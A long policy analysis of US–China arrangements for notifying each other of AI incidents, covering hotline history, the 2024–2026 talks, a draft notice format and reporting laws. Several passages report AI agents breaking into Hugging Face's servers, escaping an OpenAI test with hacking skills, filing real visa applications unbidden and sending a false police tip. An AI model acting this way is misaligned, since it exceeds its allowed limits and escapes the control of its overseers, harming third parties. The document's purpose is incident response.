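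The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. After learning that somebody had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw, the agency told Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, hackers whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted hospitals in England and universities in China because many organisations had not installed the patch.

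Since September 2021, China has required makers of digital products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The same rules bar people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Western specialists suspect that Chinese intelligence sees the reports early. American officials could therefore doubt a Chinese promise to share flaws, and Chinese officials could cite WannaCry as a reason to doubt an American one.

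The OSCE's sixteenth measure encourages states to report security flaws responsibly and share the remedies. According to the text quoted by HackerOne, a company that helps organisations receive such reports, governments should exchange this information through protected channels, including their contact points. But the measure is voluntary, so a government can report the flaws it doesn't need and keep the rest secret.

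Announcing a software flaw eventually makes the tool that exploits it useless. A developer that announces a dangerous capability in its AI model still has the model, although it may lose part of its lead. The warning may also do less to protect people. A software maker can repair a flaw for millions of users at once, but no single company can protect everyone from a model that helps people make a pathogen. Hospitals, laboratories and governments would all need time to prepare.

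A government whose AI model finds software flaws can report each flaw to the software's maker without revealing how the model found it, although a sudden flood of reports would suggest how good the model was.

A weakness in an AI model's own safeguards is closer to an ordinary software flaw, because other developers may share it and be able to fix it. But they may not know how, and a developer can't update copies of an open model that users have already downloaded. In either case, publishing the details could help attackers for much longer than it would with ordinary software.

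AI also makes secret software flaws less safe to keep. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, outsiders have about a 16 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw within three years. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to an illustrative 40 per cent, the three-year chance would be 78 per cent. A government that kept the flaw secret would then probably lose its advantage anyway, after leaving its own hospitals and power companies unprotected in the meantime.

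## How have US–China crisis lines worked, and what has been agreed on AI?

The United States and China opened a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a second line, the Defense Telephone Link, between their defence ministries in 2008. American officials wanted both for emergencies, but Chinese officials have not answered during several emergencies since then.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

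On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but identified the wrong building. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him until 14 May. By then, crowds had stoned the American embassy in Beijing and China had suspended military contacts.

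On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in both crises, according to Karson and Koh. In 2001 the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, also had trouble getting Chinese officers to answer ordinary calls. He ended the dispute by negotiating a letter of regret.

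The pattern returned in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled talks between senior commanders and on defence policy, as well as meetings on maritime safety. Karson and Koh note that it never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link but left it dormant. It did the same in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call soon after a fighter shot the balloon down. China's defence ministry refused, saying publicly that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

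Even with a willing partner, a call on the Defense Telephone Link takes 48 hours' notice to set up. A defence secretary who had asked for a call when the agents first got into Hugging Face would still have been waiting a day and a half after the agents took control of its servers.

Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that American officials had first used "Track Two" meetings, which are unofficial talks between experts, to float ideas about who should talk and about what. They then took the results into formal negotiations. Even after the leaders agreed, the defence ministers did not speak until April 2024, and the senior commanders responsible for the region did not speak until that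 September.

### The maritime safety talks

The meetings on maritime safety have accomplished more than either telephone line. The two defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, and naval and air officers have met under it in most years since. Its purpose is similar to that of the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea, but at first it only committed the two sides to consult and set no rules for ships or aircraft. Officers discussed the Hainan collision at a special meeting in Guam in September 2001. In 2014 and 2015 the two governments added voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

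American officers wanted to discuss how ships and planes could pass each other safely, but their Chinese counterparts repeatedly questioned why the Americans were there at all, since Beijing objects to military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. The talks broke off in 2022, but the officers met again in Honolulu in April 2024 and held further rounds in 2025.

It's hard to show that the rules changed anyone's behaviour. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the decade before. After the Woodside summit, American commanders reported a sharp fall in such intercepts. The rules hadn't changed, so new orders to Chinese pilots are the likelier explanation. The talks may have helped in a smaller way by giving both sides a shared vocabulary for safe flying once their leaders wanted them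 to fly safely.

### The Chinese case against hotlines

Chinese officials seldom describe the unanswered calls as failures. Their argument starts with the American planes that patrol off China's coast, when no Chinese planes patrol off California. In March 2023, Foreign Minister Qin Gang complained that Washington's talk of "guardrails" meant China should not respond when attacked. He said no guardrail would help if the United States kept speeding down the wrong road. American officials report that Chinese officials have also compared hotlines to seat belts for a reckless driver. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

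Economists would call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American planes make 1,000 flights a year near China, one flight in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, and one accident in ten leads to fighting. The two countries would then fight about once in ten years. A hotline that halved the chance of an accident leading to fighting would reduce that to once in twenty years. China would be worse off only if the United States responded by flying so much more often or more dangerously that accidents more than doubled.

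There is little sign that military talks affect how often the United States flies surveillance patrols over the South China Sea. A Beijing research group that tracks the patrols counted roughly 1,000 flights by large surveillance planes there in 2023, when most talks were frozen, and about as many in 2024, after they had resumed. The count doesn't show how close the planes came or what they would have done otherwise. But the United States seems to fly for the intelligence it collects, whether or not China will answer its calls.

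Some Western analysts suspect that Beijing also finds the uncertainty useful, since American commanders who can't count on reaching anyone may keep a greater distance. That would be dangerous, because the commanders also couldn't count on reaching anyone if a Chinese pilot made a mistake.

Chinese specialists also argue that openness favours the stronger side. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of arms control, wrote in 2013 that China's small nuclear force deterred the United States because Washington could not be sure of destroying all of it. Publishing the number and position of the missiles would have weakened that protection. So China has preferred to be open about its intentions, above all through its 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and has asked the countries with the largest arsenals to disclose and cut theirs first. This is the transparency–security trade-off for the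 weaker state. It was a good argument for most of China's nuclear history, but it becomes less persuasive as China's arsenal grows.

The argument applies to information about AI that the United States could act on, such as China's sources of computing power. The addresses used by a stray AI agent seem much less likely to help the stronger side more than the weaker one.

### Secrecy or a political signal?

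If the silences were meant to protect secrets, they should depend on what a caller might learn and continue even when relations are good. If Beijing was using them to show displeasure, they should begin with a dispute and end when the leaders decide.

Most of China's refusals to talk fit displeasure better than secrecy. In 1999 the Americans had something to explain, and Jiang would have revealed nothing by listening. In 2022 China announced its cancellations publicly, as a government would if it wanted its silence noticed. The balloon is a mixed case. Beijing called it a civilian airship that had blown off course, and a phone call would have brought awkward questions about its equipment.

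China agreed with Russia in 2009 to give notice of ballistic missile launches and extended the agreement in 2020, but it has no such agreement with the United States. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, because Chinese planners worry more about an American attack than a Russian one. In July 2024, however, China suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan, and two months later it still told the United States in advance that it was about to fire a long-range missile into the Pacific. Suspending the talks was a convenient way to protest the sales, while giving notice protected China from having the launch misread.

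Slow decision-making probably contributed too. Chinese officials rarely speak for their government before the leadership has settled on a position, so an official who answers the phone without instructions can only listen. In April 2001 the leadership first had to rely on its own navy's account of the collision.

Negotiators can ease worries about secrecy by asking for fewer facts, but that won't help if Beijing is leaving calls unanswered so that Washington will notice. Karson and Koh would put an AI channel in civilian agencies, partly because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts. After the May 2026 summit, Xi said the two countries should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels, which Karson and Koh see as a possible sign of change.

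### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At Woodside the two leaders also agreed to hold government talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

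Two technology policy officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. His appointment suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, though he also brought officials from China's science, industry and internet agencies.

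Each government then published a complaint. The United States said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had firmly opposed US restrictions on Chinese AI, and added that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Neither announced a second meeting.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published nearly identical wording. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it leaves both armed forces free to use AI to detect missile launches, sort intelligence or pass on orders. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the statement was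 possible only after years of such quiet discussions.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that the team showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

China's view of the dangers had also changed. Its 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Karson and Koh report that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. A Chinese delegation is now unlikely to dismiss the subject as academic.

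### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Days before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to open a conversation about an AI channel but had not decided what form it should take. On 19 May, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of both promoting and governing the technology, and did not mention incidents.

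Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the two sides would begin discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, probably within four to eight weeks. The two governments' accounts of the whole summit differed in a similar way. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) finds that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. On AI, a Chinese official could regard a general dialogue as the achievement, while an American official might still be waiting for a working arrangement.

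Bessent's timetable slipped. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first official AI talks under Trump would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American side. *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* (최), a Korean article based on South China Morning Post reporting, attributed the delay to disagreements over scope and timing. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing, citing the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

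The two governments eventually made the first AI discussion part of their trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a team under the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian report *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

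Adding AI to the trade talks put it before senior officials who already met regularly, but it also made the AI talks vulnerable to trade disputes. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Beijing could drop the AI talks, as it dropped military talks in 2022.

### What the two governments published in September

Xi was in Washington later that week. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening the White House issued its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own account the next day. The table compares the two accounts using the passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). For the dispute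 over terminology, it draws on The Korea Times and Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on establishing them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
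| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two governments agree on almost every substantive point. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies they count the one in New York as the first.

The difference over names has some bearing on the channel. Trump has ordered American documents to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Specialists reserve "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has built yet, so under their definition a "channel for SI incidents" would not cover any existing system. China's foreign ministry did not confirm that Xi had accepted the new term. It described the phrase as the American side's wording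 and suggested further discussion as the technology develops. If the two governments ever write a form for incident notices, they will need a definition that doesn't depend on either name.

The Chinese account also included a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reported that Xi had called during the visit for better military communication and for keeping AI "under human control". China had refused military calls in 2022 and 2023 but was now asking for more of them, at least while relations were good.

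Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at one to two years. He was refusing to share technology, which an incident channel doesn't require, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder how frank American notice of an incident would be. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favours tighter export controls, said the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow, according to VOA.

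Through October, officials worked on a basic framework for handling AI emergencies. They hoped to have it ready for the next summit and planned to settle the operating details later. According to 최, they were also considering a permanent body that would include researchers and companies. Sources told the South China Morning Post that the September agreement was still only a declaration.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

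Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel so far on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the two countries were establishing it for serious incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also expected them to compare ways of testing models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working.

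Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the United States had angered Beijing with its rule on rented chips. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Beijing went ahead with the meeting anyway, and the two leaders were openly warm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The meeting was only a modest test of whether AI talks could survive a quarrel, because none of these disputes involved Taiwan or a death, as the earlier crises had.

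American officials reported an agreement on military AI, but their descriptions varied. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and a little later he said no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might require only that a general approve the start of a campaign.

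Trump was even vaguer. He told reporters at the White House that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The day before, he had told NBC that both of them favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

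The Chinese account contains much less. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian account whose wording closely resembles official Chinese language, adds that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

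No written statement from the meeting included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That makes it weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published, and much weaker than a treaty. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but he had already used it in September, before anyone claimed an agreement on military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. Until Beijing confirms the military part, the understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

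Both armed forces also have reasons to read it loosely. On 30 September the American defence department announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. Requiring a person to approve each decision would slow either side down.

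Bessent also told CNBC, according to Frudd, that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, a remark that could hurt the incident channel. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal involved American models. If the official in charge of the American side assumes that every attack comes from China, his Chinese counterparts will expect him to treat notice of an accident as a confession.

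### What exists in December 2026

The public record at the start of December supports only a few firm statements.

| Question | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the November exchange take place? | The leaders discussed AI on 19 November | Whether officials also held a separate session, or count the leaders' meeting as the exchange |
| Is the incident channel working? | Both governments agreed in September to create it, and Bessent still spoke of establishing it on 10 November | Whether it has opened since |
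| Who answers at each end? | Bessent has led the American side of the talks and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York | Which agency would staff the channel, and whether it would have technical experts |
| What is an "incident"? | Bessent has spoken of threats to national security and of serious incidents | Any agreed definition or threshold |
| What happens after a notice? | Neither government has published a procedure | Whether the recipient must reply, and how quickly |
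| Has either side sent a notice? | Neither government has announced one | Whether they have exchanged any in private |
| Have the armed forces signed their memorandum on crisis communications? | Both sides agreed in September to sign one | Whether they have done so |

The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the leaders' November meeting. If so, the two governments kept their promise, though the meeting lasted only an hour and also covered farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, so it can't have left much time for AI. Specialists may also have met separately in private. The lack of press reports is weak evidence either way, because officials who want to discuss accidents frankly have good reason not to publicize it.

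Some gaps were clear before Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments reported by The Straits Times whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and that anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These distinctions affect staffing because a technician can compare server logs with a colleague in Beijing, but only someone senior can discuss an attack.

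An American official who learned today that a stray AI agent was inside a Chinese power company would therefore have to improvise. The embassy in Beijing could deliver a message to the foreign ministry, or the president could try the leaders' hotline. Bessent could probably reach He Lifeng fastest, since they spoke as recently as 6 November. But that call was about trade, and He Lifeng would still have to find someone in Beijing who could trace the agent.

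## What can a state say about an AI danger without giving away an advantage?

An official who knew whom to call about a stray AI agent would still have to decide what to tell them. Most research on that decision concerns planned meetings and joint projects, where participants can choose a harmless subject, but it also helps with the harder case of an urgent warning.

### Safer and riskier subjects

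Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of AI safety research against the four dangers of cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives the rival an opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
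| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols have the lowest risk ratings. They include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should receive which facts about one, so the groundwork for a warning channel is among the safest things rivals could work on together. Rivals that develop verification methods together could reduce the risk of a hidden backdoor by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

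Evaluations are riskier to share because the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also make it more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A demanding test of a dangerous skill also gives a rival a target to train towards. Tests for false or biased answers are less sensitive. Among shared infrastructure, testing software reveals little, but one partner could use a jointly owned computing cluster for military work.

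The ratings are specialists' judgements rather than measurements. They also leave out the benefits of each project, so a low risk rating doesn't show that a project is worth doing.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes two tests for subjects that American and Chinese experts might discuss at unofficial meetings. The first is whether a discussion would spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. Even safety research can fail this test. Research into what happens inside models, for instance, seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

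The second test is whether a discussion would reveal, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's systems are. A rival that learned this could prepare countermeasures, attack a weak point, or act more boldly because it was less uncertain about what it faced. Participants might disclose such facts deliberately, hoping to build trust, or by accident, since it is hard to describe where a company is investing without hinting at what it can already do.

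Many subjects pass both tests, including lessons from regulation, ways an accident could become a catastrophe, and methods for noticing that a system is behaving oddly. Guest and Williams also considered it fairly safe to share technical details of tests for abilities that would help a model evade oversight. That advice looks less safe now, because the agents that got out of OpenAI's test in 2026 used hacking skills that a government would want to keep secret.

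### A narrow channel and a standing dialogue

Elmgren and Koh propose a channel between the two governments that would impose no enforceable commitments. It would stay bilateral, because more members would bring more political agendas. Both governments would formally recognise it and periodically renew it, and staff would exchange routine messages so that the channel was already in use before the first real emergency.

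The proposal's three tiers determine when officials use the channel and how it works. Elmgren and Koh also borrow the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. A weekly exchange about new kinds of failure would need only a technician at each end, a notice of an incident would need someone on duty at night, and joint work to contain an agent would need engineers who could talk to each other for hours.

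The State Department could run the American end of the channel with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification system, with a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI centre could copy this, with a deputy from CAISSI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has the technical staff and is close to the senior leadership. The Cyberspace Administration is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh propose that it take part as a state body.

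The United States has already moved away from this plan. The Treasury has led the American side of the AI talks. The White House has assigned Emil Michael, the defence department's head of research, to design a system for companies' incident reports, and the director of national intelligence leads the task force he belongs to. Chinese officials could reasonably assume that any notice they sent would go straight to American intelligence agencies and the military. A civilian office that received the notices would help only if it also controlled who else saw them.

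Another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends regular meetings modelled on the two countries' maritime safety talks. Officials would agree on definitions, share information about risks and regulation, set procedures for notices, and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as stray drones.

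The two proposals complement each other, since a notice is much easier to understand if both sides have already agreed on what its terms mean. But China broke off the maritime talks in 2022, and a dialogue built the same way could stop just as suddenly. The governments would be wise to write down early whatever the channel needs to keep working if the meetings stop.

### Which events deserve a notice?

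The definition Elmgren and Koh use requires danger to life or property and an urgent, large-scale response. In October 2026, American agencies adopted a much broader one for domestic use. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions. If somebody hijacked the agent with hidden text in a document, the agencies would not treat the agent as the primary cause.

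*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. This looks like a control incident under the American definition, but hardly one that warrants alerting Beijing.

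The break-in at Hugging Face would also be a control incident, but it might not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, because it put nobody's life in danger and the company handled it without a large-scale response. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing could easily have taken it for espionage. A threshold based only on damage would therefore exclude some of the events where a notice is most useful.

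*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* suggests other grounds for raising an alert, such as a need for several countries to act together to contain the spread, or a near miss that reveals a danger to other developers. Rivals also need to consider whether the other government would probably mistake the event for an attack. The power-company case would meet that test as soon as the agent got in, before it had broken anything.

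### A notice about an escaped agent

Suppose the developer has now found its agent in the foreign power company's network and told its government. The table shows a draft of the first message, with invented details. Each field is checked against Guest and Williams's tests and for what it might reveal about the sender's security.

| Field | What the first message could say | What it reveals | What to delay or leave out |
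|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Active in the network from 21:10 to 02:35 UTC | Little, since the victim's own records show it | When the operator noticed, which shows how good its monitoring is |
| Systems affected | The network entered, and two internet addresses the agent used | Which hosting company the developer uses | Victims in other countries; technical details of the way in, until there is a repair |
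| Whether ordered | The operator reports no instruction to enter this network; government checks continue | The government's limited knowledge | The agent's full instructions |
| Containment steps | Operator stopped the agent at 02:35; search for copies continues | That control failed, and roughly for how long | How the alarms and shut-off work |
| Help wanted | Keep all records; disconnect one named server; report any activity after 02:35 | What the sender cannot see or do for itself | Nothing the recipient needs in order to help |
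| Model identity | A general-purpose model whose weights are not public | That a model of this kind can carry out such an intrusion | Name, version, test scores and training methods |
| Evidence | Digital fingerprints of three stolen passwords and of the agent's full log | Almost nothing at this stage | The log itself, which may show how the agent works |

The addresses and times matter most because the power company can check them immediately. They also pass both of Guest and Williams's tests, since nobody could use them to build a better model.

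"Whether ordered" is the hardest field to answer honestly. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel, but a sender can describe what its own operator told the agent to do without accusing anyone. The form could offer four answers: the operator instructed it, somebody hijacked it, neither, or not yet known. Officials should be able to choose "not yet known" without embarrassment, because one who writes "neither" after a single call to the company may have to withdraw it the next day.

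A state can often describe a model without naming it. Engineers can infer from a label such as "general-purpose, weights not public" that a stray copy would mean a serious theft and that an ordinary user is unlikely to be running one. If the agent runs on an open model, naming the model gives away no advantage and helps defenders. The Chinese company Z.ai and the research group Concordia have proposed sorting models into green, yellow and red groups by how safe they are to release. If both governments used such groups, a notice could give a colour instead of a name, though a red label would reveal that the sender had a powerful model.

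Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the United States and China would each promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). If a gang in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might have to report an attack it knew nothing about. The duty would be easier to carry out if it depended on who operated the agent rather than on whose model was used.

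Secrecy and usefulness conflict most when the warning concerns a software flaw that nobody has repaired. A power company needs to fix the flaw, but the rival's hackers could use a full description to exploit it elsewhere. The state sending the warning could instead recommend a precaution, such as turning off remote maintenance until the end of the week, and send the details to the software's maker. Hackers could still infer from the precaution roughly where the flaw is, so the maker would have to repair it quickly.

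The two governments should also agree in advance which fields both will normally leave blank. If innocent and guilty governments would both withhold the model's name, its absence is not evidence of guilt or innocence. Without such an agreement, each government could mistake any blank for a sign of guilt, as American officials did when Saddam Hussein restricted inspectors' access to his palaces.

The government might send a first message within an hour of learning the facts. A second message, a day later, could correct the first and report whether the search had found copies. The government could explain the cause a month later, at one of the review meetings that Godek and Elmgren propose, by which time the flaw should be fixed.

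### The company must tell its own government first

None of this can happen until the developer notices the problem and reports it. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what, when and how to report.

The White House has called incident reporting compulsory but has not yet made it a legal duty. On 9 October, its new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents with their models and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. Eight days later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason for considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The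 task force was still drafting national standards when it met on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Its recommendations are due in early February 2027.

Lee and Hedlin confirm in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to create such a duty have stalled in Congress. The incident guidance that federal agencies published on 16 October is voluntary, but it calls for some of what a notice to a foreign government would need, including tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did.

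| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force statement, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately, but with no stated penalty |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
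| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents that raise the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| China's cyber incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Operators of the affected networks | Incidents in the top three of four levels of severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other companies |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California's reporting threshold is so high that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below it. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation to fill what it called a gap in federal oversight.

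China's deadlines are much shorter, but they apply mainly to the victim. *AI incident reporting*, a review of the subject, describes a December 2023 draft that already required serious cyber incidents to be reported within an hour. A Chinese power company would have to report an intruder in its network almost at once, but a Chinese laboratory whose agent had damaged only a foreign network might have no clear duty under these rules. Large American electricity companies also have to report serious cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them. In both countries, the victim's government will therefore probably know about a break-in days before the developer's government does, and will have to be the first to ask about it.

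China has other powers over its developers. Lee and Hedlin write that the Cyberspace Administration recently required developers to control their models' behaviour, make models traceable, test their security and guard against loss of control. Beijing has also sent officials to laboratories to discuss restricting the most advanced releases. But at least five agencies share oversight, some lack technical staff, and many of the best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records.

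The United States has roughly the opposite problem. CAISI has the expertise and the companies' cooperation, but it cannot compel them to report, and its budget is only $15 million a year. Britain spends nearly $90 million on its equivalent, though its developers released one notable model last year and America's released 59. Unless agencies can both assess models and order others to act, a leaders' agreement produces "a channel rather than a process", in the words of Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

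A legal duty to report wouldn't help with incidents that the company hasn't noticed. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer reports that the company detected it only in late September. The company told the police in early October. A strict deadline could have shortened only the time between detecting the tip and telling the police.

Companies also fear that a candid report will be used to sue or prosecute them. At the November meeting, American officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026). That would probably bring in more reports, but it could give companies less reason to prevent accidents if it covered the harm as well as the act of reporting, so protecting only the report would be safer.

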